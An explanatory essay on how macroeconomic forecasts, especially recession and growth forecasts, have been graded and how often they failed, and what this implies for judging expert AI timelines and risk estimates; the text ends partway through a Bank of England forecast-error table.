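# What Macroeconomic Forecasting Records Imply for Trusting Expert AI Timelines and Risk Estimates

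## The two kinds of forecast and how forecasts are graded

Macroeconomic forecasters predict growth, inflation, unemployment and similar measures of whole economies, usually over the next few quarters or years. Central banks, governments and private firms have employed them for decades. Statistical offices publish the outcomes soon afterwards, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence is newer. The best-known AI forecasts are *AI timelines*, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of ability (often as a probability for each year), and *risk estimates*, which give the probability that AI causes a stated catastrophe by a stated date. Most of those dates are years or decades away, so the main AI forecasts can't yet be compared with outcomes.

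Some outside record is needed because the AI field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose date has arrived and which someone can check against the facts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, identified this gap and called for influential AI models to receive the kind of independent scrutiny that macroeconomic projections already receive.

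### The economic forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is a quarterly panel of US economists. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) dates the survey's first round to the end of 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990, with about 40 panelists on average. Panelists are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts for years. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the panelists all forecast as part of their jobs and have long track records. Most of those who answered a one-time question about their methods said they start from a computer model and adjust it using their judgment.

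Consensus Economics, a private firm, has polled economists every month since 1989 and now polls more than 1,000. Its headline figure for each country is the mean of the panelists' forecasts, according to LSEG's *Economic Data* page. The mean or median of a panel's forecasts is called a *consensus forecast*, whether or not the panelists agree.

The International Monetary Fund publishes its *World Economic Outlook* each April and October, with shorter updates in between. Fund staff produce the forecasts, which cover nearly all member countries, so international comparisons usually use them.

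The Bank of England's staff prepare a forecast each quarter under the guidance of the committee that sets interest rates. For many years the Bank drew it as a *fan chart*, a graph whose shaded bands widen over the forecast period. An outside review by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended retiring the chart and using scenarios more (Aikman and Barwell, 2026). In spring 2026 the Bank published no central forecast. Taylor, a member of the committee, could cite only one recent precedent in the speech *Central reservations*, from May 2020. The July *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) has a central projection and two scenarios, which the Bank warns do not cover the full range of risks.

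### The AI forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of those 2,778 researchers. The survey's central question was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organizers cautioned that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting, whereas SPF panelists are included because they forecast for a living.

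The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts on threats such as nuclear war, engineered disease and AI, and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann explain that researchers originally gave the label "superforecaster" to the top 2% of entrants in earlier forecasting tournaments. The 169 XPT participants forecast long-run dangers and dozens of nearer-term events, and the organizers paid them for persuading one another.

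The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month, so it can detect when they change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

Some influential AI timelines come from small groups that build a model, most prominently the AI Futures Project. Its model first used the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete to predict when coding would be automated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how fast the speed-up is doubling and extend that trend to the level they think full automation requires. In November the group forecast a later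 milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that this will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Readers can inspect every assumption in this kind of forecast, which they can't do with a survey answer, but it rests on the judgment of very few people.

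### Capability, economic effects and risk

AI forecasts predict different kinds of things, though public discussion often groups them together. A *capability forecast* concerns what AI systems can do. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could exist for years before many employers used it. A forecast of *economic effects* concerns growth, jobs or wages, which also depend on regulation, cost and habit. A *risk estimate* concerns a harm, which depends on what people do with the systems and how well safeguards work.

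Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate beliefs about how fast AI will progress from beliefs about its economic effects. The respondents were economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Each gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario and overall. Economists on average gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run baseline. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists forecast growth of 3.5%. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI does to an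 economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it arrives. So a correct growth forecast would be weak evidence that the forecaster's AI timeline was also right.

Risk estimates are even more sensitive to wording. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a LEAP round from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These last two numbers are conditional forecasts, and at least one of them can never be graded because at most one of the scenarios will occur.

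Statistical offices publish the figures used to grade economic forecasts, but people who write questions about AI often have to create their own way to decide the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's own panelists agree that such a system exists. This rule is workable, but it makes the outcome a matter of expert opinion in a way that last year's inflation rate is not.

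### Grading a number, a probability and a range

A *point forecast* is a single number for a future quantity, such as 2% growth next year. Its error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of these gaps, ignoring their direction. If someone forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 2% for three years, and actual growth is 1%, 3.5% and 2%, the errors are 1, 0.5 and 0 percentage points, and the mean absolute error is 0.5 points. Errors usually depend on the *horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, so graders compare forecasts with the same horizon.

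Even this simple measure is ambiguous. Statistical offices revise GDP for years, and Clements and colleagues note that SPF panelists are not told which version to forecast. It is also unclear whether a panelist's number is the mean, the median or the most likely value of the distribution they have in mind. The choice matters when risks are lopsided, because the median minimizes expected absolute error while the mean minimizes expected squared error.

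For the probability of an event, the standard grade is the *Brier score*:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Graders average the score over many forecasts, and lower is better. Being certain and right every time scores 0, being certain and wrong every time scores 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) Late in 2025, SPF panelists gave a 24.0% chance that US GDP would fall in the first quarter of 2026, a number that the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* tracks. That forecast scores 0.58 if GDP falls and 0.06 if it does not. The 24.0% is the chance of one quarter of falling output, which is not the same as a recession.

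The square is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging can only make the expected grade worse. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty the forecaster cannot remove by being honest. Of course this works only on people who care about the score, and Clements and colleagues note that survey panelists may have other aims, such as making sure the outcome falls comfortably inside their stated range.

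A *density forecast* is a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity. SPF panelists supply one by dividing 100% among a set of bins. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) gives an example from May 2024, when panelists put an average of 40% on core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) landing between 2.5% and 2.9% that year. Trimming 10% of the probability from each end of a distribution leaves an 80% interval. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that land inside such intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%. If only half the outcomes land inside, the forecaster's intervals were too narrow for the accuracy achieved, which is called *overprecision*.

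Useless forecasts can easily achieve high coverage. An interval from −20% to +20% would contain growth in almost every peacetime year of a rich country's history. Graders therefore also look at the interval's width, or use the ranked probability score. This score applies the Brier idea to the cumulative probability at each bin boundary, so it penalizes a distant miss more than a near one.

An AI timeline is also a density forecast, with years in place of inflation rates. Grace and colleagues collected three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's pairs, and averaged the curves. Averaging is a *pooling rule*, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that the analyst makes judgment calls in both the fitting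 and the pooling.

### Calibration, resolution and skill

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. *Resolution* is how much a forecaster's probabilities differ between cases that turn out differently, and is unrelated to a question "resolving". A forecaster can have either without much of the other.

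Suppose two economists each forecast the probability of a recession for ten successive years, and two of those years have a recession. The steady economist says 20% every year. The varying economist says 60% in three years, including the two with recessions, and 5% in the other seven. The start of a recession is a *turning point*, a moment when a series changes direction or pace.

| | Recession years (2) | Other years (8) | Mean Brier score |
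|---|---|---|---|
| Steady economist | 20%, 20% | 20% eight times | 0.160 |
| Varying economist | 60%, 60% | 60% once, 5% seven times | 0.070 |

The steady economist is perfectly calibrated, since recessions came in exactly 20% of the years, but has given no hint of which years to worry about. The varying economist is slightly off: the 60% years brought recessions two times in three, and the 5% years brought none. An exact identity shows how much each quality counts:

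Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The last term depends only on how common recessions were, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 for both economists. The steady economist has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so their score is 0.160. The varying economist has a calibration error of 0.003 and a resolution of 0.093, so their score is 0.003 − 0.093 + 0.160 = 0.070.

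*Skill* is improvement over a *benchmark forecast*, a simple rule such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "the usual frequency". For Brier scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the benchmark's. Against a rule of saying 20% every year, the varying economist has a skill of 0.56 and the steady economist has none. A fair benchmark uses only what people knew at the time, so it can't rely on the fact that this decade would have two recessions. The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a forecaster shows any skill. In AI, where many measures climb steeply, "no change" is much easier to beat than "the trend continues".

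Ten years is such a short record that a single event can reverse the ranking. If one of the two recessions had come in a year when the economist with varying forecasts gave it a 5% chance, that economist's score would have been 0.180 instead of 0.070, worse than the score of the colleague whose forecast never changed.

This problem is acute for AI timelines because HLMI can arrive only once. Part of the forecast can be graded early. The 2023 survey put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, which will score 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. But the probabilities for 2028, 2029 and later years all concern the same arrival, so grading each of them adds far less information than grading the same number of separate events would. Extinction forecasts are nearly impossible to grade. The median XPT expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster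 gave 1%. If humanity survives, their scores will be 0.0036 and 0.0001, too small a difference to be much of a basis for deciding who was right. If it doesn't, no one will be left to grade the forecasts. Partly for this reason, the Forecasting Research Institute included shorter-run questions. As these resolve, researchers can measure whether the people who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050.

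## Why economists miss recessions

Economists have a longer record of forecasting recessions than any other turning point. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) has the broadest count, covering forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which output fell, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. For each country-year, it uses up to 24 monthly forecasts from Consensus Economics, starting in January of the year before, and four from the IMF.

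A forecast counted as predicting a recession if it put growth below zero. In April of the year before each recession, the private-sector consensus forecast predicted 5 of the 153 recessions.

| Forecast made in | Recessions missed, of 153: private / IMF | False alarms, of 1,153 other years: private / IMF | Average private error in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 / 147 | 8 / 14 | −5.9 |
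| October, year before | 139 / 136 | 18 / 11 | −4.8 |
| April, same year | 69 / 72 | 27 / 24 | −2.0 |
| October, same year | 35 / 40 | 33 / 27 | −0.4 |

All five early successes came from the 83 recessions of 2008 and later. The consensus had missed every one of the 70 before that.

Forecasts for recession years started close to the average for all years, at about 3% growth in advanced economies and 4.5% in emerging ones. Around the middle of the preceding year they began to fall below their usual path, so economists did notice a problem. But they lowered their forecasts in small steps, and by April of the recession year they were predicting just over half of the recessions and expecting much milder ones than occurred. Forecasts caught up only as the year ended. For the United States in 2009, the consensus started at about 3% growth in January 2008 and finished near −3%.

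The IMF's staff and the private panels made almost the same mistakes, with a correlation between their errors above 0.9. In October forecasts for the following year, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14. So when an official body and a panel of bank economists agreed that growth would continue, their agreement was little extra reason to believe it.

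Forecasters also missed booms. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasts for boom years also started near the usual figure and moved too little, and were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. Reluctance to deliver bad news therefore doesn't fully explain why forecasters miss recessions.

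### Why a sensible point forecast rarely shows a recession

The test of whether forecast growth is below zero is harsher than it looks. Suppose an economist sees a 20% chance that output falls by 1.5% next year and an 80% chance that it grows by 2.5%. The mean of that distribution is

0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.7

so the economist forecasts growth of 1.7%. In this simplified case 1.7% can't happen, but no other single number has a smaller expected squared error. That error is 2.56 for a forecast of 1.7%, against 12.8 for a forecast of −1.5%. If the chance of recession is p, the mean is 2.5 − 4p, which turns negative only when p passes 62.5%. An economist who thinks a recession is more likely than not, at 60%, still forecasts growth of 0.1%. Someone who reports the median instead would switch at 50%, which is also a high bar for an event that occurs in about one year in eight.

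In real surveys, too, forecasters have put high odds on a downturn while predicting growth. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), panelists on average put the chance of a fall in GDP at 44% to 49% for each quarter of 2023, yet their median forecast was for growth in all four. In January 2023, economists polled by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a recession within a year at 61% and forecast growth of 0.2% over 2023, according to EconomicGreenfield (2023), a blog that quoted the survey. *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession* (Stekler and Talwar, 2011) documented the same pattern in the *Journal*'s panel at the start of that recession. Between November 2007 and March 2008 the panel sharply raised its recession odds, while its average forecasts kept growth positive in every quarter of 2008.

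This arithmetic explains why the forecasts stayed above zero, but not why the consensus forecasts made in the spring of the year before a recession were barely weaker than usual. In the example, raising the chance of recession from 12% to 40% should lower the growth forecast from about 2% to 0.9%. An informed forecaster would therefore have given visibly weaker, though still positive, numbers before recession years.

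### How well recession probabilities did

It is fairer to grade economists on the probability they give for a recession. In each round, SPF forecasters estimate the chance that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) grades the panel's average answers from late 1968 to mid-2004, when GDP fell in 20 quarters, or 14% of them.

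| Quarter forecast | Average probability when GDP then fell | Average probability when it did not | Skill against always saying 14% | False-alarm rate needed to catch 90% of declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 56% | 14% | 0.36 | 16% |
| 1 ahead | 38% | 16% | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2 ahead | 26% | 17% | 0.05 | 64% |
| 3 ahead | 19% | 17% | 0.00 | 81% |
| 4 ahead | 18% | 18% | −0.05 | 91% |

The panel was good at recognizing a decline already under way and useful one quarter ahead. Four quarters ahead it gave the same 18% whether or not GDP went on to fall. To catch nine declines in ten at that distance, a user would have had to treat almost any forecast as a warning, and would have raised the alarm in 91% of the quarters when nothing happened. Yet the probabilities passed calibration tests at every horizon. A year out, the panel resembled the economist who says 20% every year: well calibrated,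 with no resolution. (The 14% benchmark is slightly unfair, because it relies on hindsight.)

*Forecasting Recessions* (Rudebusch and Williams, 2008) tested whether better forecasts were possible. It compared the panel's forecasts with those of a model that used only the slope of the yield curve, which is the interest rate on 10-year US government debt minus the rate on 3-month debt. The slope is usually positive, but it often turns negative, or "inverts", after the central bank has raised short-term rates to cool the economy. For each quarter, the model estimated the probability of a later fall in GDP from how the slope had related to such falls in the past, using only data that forecasters had at the time.

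For the current quarter, the panel had smaller errors than the model, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Three and four quarters ahead, the model was significantly more accurate on most measures. Squaring the reported errors four quarters ahead gives Brier scores of 0.097 for the model and 0.117 for the panel. Always forecasting the actual frequency of declines would have scored about 0.11, so the model did modestly better than that rule and the panel did worse. The model remained more accurate after 1987, when its usefulness was already well known, and in those years the best combination of the two forecasts four quarters ahead gave the panel no weight. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the comparison with the 2007–09 recession included and reached the same result.

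### The 2023 recession that never came

In 2022 economists made the opposite mistake. They expected the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases, meant to fight inflation, to cause a recession in 2023, but none came. The consensus odds stood at about 65% for most of that year, according to Fortune (2023). *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) cites a poll in which 85% of economists predicted a recession, and a separate forecast that put the probability at 100%. The 85% is the share of economists who expected a recession, and each of them might have put the chance at only 55%. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the probability of a fall in GDP four quarters ahead reached 43.5%, the highest since the series began in 1968, according to the money manager Fisher Investments (2023). The economist Jason Furman said on The Ringer that forecasters basically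 never predict recessions, but that this time they had.

The economy instead grew by 3.1% in 2023, up from less than 1% the year before, according to the news article *Economists Predicted a Recession. So Far They’ve Been Wrong*. GDP rose in all four quarters, so the SPF's probabilities of a fall in each quarter have an average Brier score of 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. A constant 14% forecast would have scored 0.02. One year can't show that a 65% forecast was badly calibrated, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. But the panel was slow to drop its concern. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), the average chance of a fall in GDP was still 31.8% for the current quarter, and panelists had raised their estimates for the next three quarters.

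The yield curve did no better when it inverted in the autumn of 2022. Economists at BMO, a Canadian bank, noted that inversions had preceded all seven US recessions from 1969 until the pandemic, by an average of 12 months, with a false alarm in 1966. The New York Fed's yield-curve model still gave a 56% chance of a recession by June 2025, NBC Los Angeles reported. The economy was still growing three years after the inversion, which made this the longest false alarm in at least half a century, according to Xie's *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz*. Seven recessions are too few to establish how often the signal fails.

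### Missed recessions against false alarms

Forecasters can miss fewer recessions only if they accept more false alarms or get better information. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026), a San Francisco Fed study, measured this trade-off for two kinds of data. "Hard" data are measured quantities and prices, such as output, employment and interest rates. "Soft" data reflect beliefs and mood, drawn from consumer surveys and the tone of news coverage. The researchers trained the same type of statistical model on each. For each month from August 1999, they used only information available to forecasters at the time to estimate the probability of a recession at any point in the following six months. They counted a probability of 25% or more as a warning.

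| | Soft data | Hard data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings, of 43 months with a recession in the next six | 23 | 17 |
| False alarms, of 273 other months | 64 | 17 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 26% | 50% |

Soft data gave six more correct warnings but also 47 more false ones. Much of the difference comes from a few episodes. In July 2022, when consumers were gloomy and jobs plentiful, the soft-data model put the recession risk at 61% and the hard-data model put it near zero. A model using both put it at 13%. The combined model also did well in September 2007, when it put the risk at 88% and the single-data models put it at 25% or less. But in April 2025 it put the risk at 47%, and no recession followed. Neither kind of data gave any warning of the 2020 recession.

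These results rest on 43 months in and around just three recessions. In 25 of those months, a recession had already begun, so a warning was easier to give and less useful. The models' ranking also depends on the cutoff. The hard-data model balances missed months and false alarms better at 25%, but the soft-data model does at 50%.

The right cutoff for preparing for a recession depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If missing a recession would cost three times as much as preparing for one needlessly, it makes sense to act on a 25% chance. A central bank, a pension fund and a restaurant owner face different costs, so they could reasonably respond differently to the same probability. This is one more reason for forecasters to publish the probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction.

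### Testing the explanations

Economists have offered many reasons for the misses, and most of them can be checked against the record. The simplest is that recessions are rare. When an event occurs in 12% of years, a sensible forecaster will seldom think it more likely than not. This weakens the well-known criticism in Smirnov and Avdeeva's *Wishful Bias in Predicting US Recessions* (2016) that low probabilities before recessions are a sign of excessive optimism. The paper found that from 1968 to 2015 there was never a quarter in which most SPF panelists gave at least a 50% chance of a fall in GDP three or four quarters ahead. But any honest forecaster will seem optimistic if judged only on the periods before recessions, just as any weather forecaster will if judged only on rainy days. Over all quarters, Rudebusch and Williams found that the panel's probabilities were on average slightly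 too high. Rarity doesn't explain, however, why the panel gave the same 18% probability before good quarters and bad ones.

Poor data account for part of the failure. The committee that dates US recessions has taken about seven months on average to announce that one has begun. Stekler and Talwar noted that early GDP figures for 2008 showed no decline until the third quarter, although the recession had started in December 2007. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving their hard-data model fully revised figures, which forecasters did not have at the time. They scored the model on a scale where 1 is perfect and higher scores mean that it combines few misses with few false alarms across all possible cutoffs. Compared with the data available at the time, the revised data raised the score only slightly for recessions within six months, from 0.478 to 0.503, but much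 more for recessions within twelve months, from 0.315 to 0.538. Better data would help, but even with final figures the model was far from reliable.

Some recessions, most clearly the pandemic one, come from shocks that no economist could be expected to foresee. But shocks are a weaker excuse for missing earlier recessions. Smirnov and Avdeeva found that in the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, the SPF's growth forecasts turned negative only after Iraq invaded Kuwait, after the September 11 attacks and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, respectively. By their dating, the economy had already peaked before each shock, so the shocks may have deepened these recessions and made them obvious but did not start them. An and colleagues found much the same pattern of misses when they left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

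The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements stressed *structural breaks*, lasting changes in how an economy behaves. The most damaging for forecasters is a shift in a series' long-run average. Suppose a country's average growth drops from 3% to 1%, but a forecasting model still predicts that growth will move halfway back to 3% each year. If growth stays at 1%, the model will forecast 2% every year, a point too high, until someone changes it. Structural breaks explain these repeated errors better than they explain why forecasters miss the start of an ordinary recession, after which growth usually recovers.

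Being alert to changes in the economy is not enough either. Rudebusch and Williams observed that forecasters have often dismissed an inverted yield curve because they believed the economy had changed. Up to 2007, doing so made their forecasts less accurate than those of a model that assumed no change, but in 2022 the same argument would have been correct.

Policy can also distort the record. If a central bank cuts interest rates whenever economists warn of a recession, and the cuts work, the warnings look like false alarms, and the recessions that still occur are mostly those economists didn't foresee. Suppose 20 recessions are on the way, forecasters foresee 10 of them, and the central bank prevents 8 of those 10. The record will then contain 12 recessions, of which forecasters foresaw 2, along with 8 apparent false alarms. Forecasters will seem to have foreseen a sixth of recessions when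 they foresaw half.

Interest rates take several quarters to affect output, so policy has a better chance of averting a recession that is a year away than one due next quarter. That fits the SPF's record of useful warnings at short range and none at long range. But policy did not prevent some recessions that the yield curve had signaled about a year ahead, so the panel could have warned of some too. A policy rescue also doesn't explain why the recession forecast for 2023 didn't happen, because the Federal Reserve was still raising rates that year. Stekler and Talwar suggest that in 2008 some economists may have trusted policy too much and assumed it would avert or soften the downturn.

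Last, forecasters may have reason to avoid predicting a recession they suspect is coming, because being wrong alone can damage a reputation more than being right would help it. This may influence economists who publish forecasts under their own names, but the SPF does not reveal which panelist made which forecast, and its panel still gave no useful warning a year ahead. Fear of predicting recessions also would not explain the missed booms, while a general tendency to revise forecasts slowly could contribute to both kinds of error.

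No single explanation covers the whole record. The evidence best supports the view that economists have little information about recessions more than two quarters away, and that for decades they neglected some of the information they had.

### Breaks and dated AI forecasts

An AI timeline or a forecast of AI's economic effects usually reaches the public as one central number, which, like a central growth forecast, doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks a break from the trend is. Two forecasters could both give 2040 as their median year for HLMI, while one puts the chance of its arriving by 2030 at 5% and the other at 30%. Likewise, a median forecast that growth will stay near its usual rate is compatible with almost no chance of an AI-driven boom or with a 40% chance. To find out how likely forecasters think a sudden acceleration or a stall is, someone has to ask them for that probability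 directly.

Forecasters can miss breaks in a trend even when such breaks are common. Recessions occurred in about one country-year in eight, yet economists forecasting in April of the year before missed 148 of 153 of them. The faster AI trend after 2024 may have surprised many people, but their surprise is weak evidence of how often such changes happen. Estimating that frequency requires counting all the breaks, including the ones that forecasters missed.

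## How quickly accuracy fades with distance into the future

The SPF's recession probabilities held no useful information four quarters ahead. Forecasts of other quantities also lose accuracy with distance, and at some horizon they become no better than a number anyone could look up. For a series that fluctuates around a stable level, such as GDP growth, that number is the long-run average. Researchers therefore compare two squared errors:

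ratio at horizon h = (expected squared error of forecasts made h periods ahead) ÷ (variance of the series)

The variance is the expected squared error of someone who always forecasts the long-run average. Suppose growth typically strays from its average by 1.5 percentage points, so its variance is 2.25. If a forecaster's typical error is 0.9 points, the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.81 ÷ 2.25 = 0.36, which is 64% less squared error than forecasting the average would give. The longest useful horizon is the last one before this ratio reaches 1. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, call this point the *content horizon*. They compare it to the limit in weather forecasting, where a meteorologist asked for the temperature on a date one year away would give the historical average for that date.

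A forecaster who knows nothing useful can still achieve a ratio of 1 by forecasting the average. The ratio rises above 1 when forecasts move around for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For someone who uses information well,

expected squared error = variance of the series − variance of the forecasts

so good forecasts should vary less and less as the horizon lengthens. Economists' forecasts do flatten in this way. For Austria, Belgium and Denmark, panels forecasting growth two years ahead nearly always chose a figure between 2% and 3%, as Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, found. A flat long-range forecast is therefore no sign of laziness, but it gives the user little beyond the average.

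### Persistence sets the horizon

How soon the ratio reaches 1 depends largely on *persistence*, which is how long a departure from the average lasts. Suppose a fixed share φ of any gap between a series and its average survives each quarter, and everything else that happens is unpredictable. If φ is 0.5 and the series now stands 2 points above its average, the best forecast is 1 point above for next quarter and half a point above for the quarter after that. The ratio is

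1 − φ^(2h)

and the share of squared error that the forecaster can remove is φ^(2h).

| Share of a gap that survives each quarter | Error removed 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead | Last quarter with at least 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 2 |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 96% | 85% | 72% | 74 |

The useful horizon ranges from six months in the first row to more than 18 years in the last, although the forecaster is equally competent in each. In this idealized case the ratio never quite reaches 1, so the table uses a 5% cutoff. Real forecasters have to estimate the average and the persistence from limited data, and at long enough horizons their estimation errors outweigh the little information that remains.

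### Measured horizons for growth and inflation

Three studies measured how far ahead different kinds of forecast remain useful. Galbraith and Tkacz tested statistical models, some of which drew on more than 200 data series. The other two evaluated the consensus forecasts of Consensus Economics' panels. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) developed formal tests of whether the ratio is below 1 and whether forecasts are positively correlated with outcomes.

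| | Places and period | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbraith and Tkacz | US and Canada, 1969–2004 | Little content beyond the shortest horizons (quarterly growth) | At least 36 months |
| Isiklar and Lahiri | 18 developed countries, 1989–2004 | About 18 months (annual growth) | Not studied |
| Breitung and Knüppel | Seven large economies and the euro area, 1996–2016 | Median of 1.5 or 2 quarters, depending on the test (quarterly growth) | Median of 3 quarters |

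The growth results conflict less than they seem to, because annual growth is the change in average output from one year to the next. If output rises by 1% in every quarter of this year and then stops growing on January 1, next year's average output will still be about 1.5% above this year's. A forecaster writing in December can therefore get much of next year's annual figure right without foreseeing anything that happens next year, but this carryover doesn't help with forecasts of quarterly growth.

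Isiklar and Lahiri's 18-month figure means that forecasts made more than 18 months ahead were no better than the panels' first attempt, made 24 months ahead. They also compared the panels with a "no change" rule, which forecasts that growth will equal the previous year's. About two years ahead, the panels beat this rule in only seven of the 18 countries, and in Ireland and Portugal they didn't beat it until 10 or 11 months before the end of the target year. But the comparison is partly unfair at long range, because forecasters working more than 12 months ahead don't yet know the previous year's growth. When the benchmark was instead the average growth of the past ten years, the panels were more accurate at every horizon in most cases.

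For inflation, the gap between 36 months and three quarters probably reflects the periods studied. Inflation was far higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s, so anyone who knew only which decade it was could beat a single average over both. Galbraith and Tkacz warned that such a shift in the average can make forecasts seem useful further ahead than they are. In the later period, inflation in most of these economies stayed fairly close to a stable level, so forecasters had no such advantage. Even three quarters overstates forecasters' skill, because the inflation rate compares prices with those a year earlier and forecasters already know part of that change. Breitung and Knüppel calculated that this knowledge alone should make forecasts informative for about three quarters.

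Forecasts can stay informative further ahead when policy changes are announced in advance. Breitung and Knüppel left out the periods affected by large changes in Japan's sales tax, which the government had announced well ahead. When they included those periods, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters, the longest horizon they tested.

These short horizons are estimates of what forecasters achieved, and better forecasts may have been possible. Breitung and Knüppel caution that their tests can miss weak predictive power, especially in small samples, and that a forecaster who overlooks information will appear to reach the limit of predictability too early. The SPF's panelists, for example, failed to use information in the yield curve about recessions a year ahead.

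### The Bank of England against its rivals

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the Bank's own forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. It measures typical errors with the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The comparisons below divide another forecaster's error by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The autoregressive model forecasts inflation using only recent inflation figures.

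| Inflation forecasts | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's typical error, 2015–19 (points) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bank's typical error, 2022–25 (points) | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Autoregressive model's error ÷ Bank's, 2015–25 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outside forecasters' error ÷ Bank's, 2015–25 | not available | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

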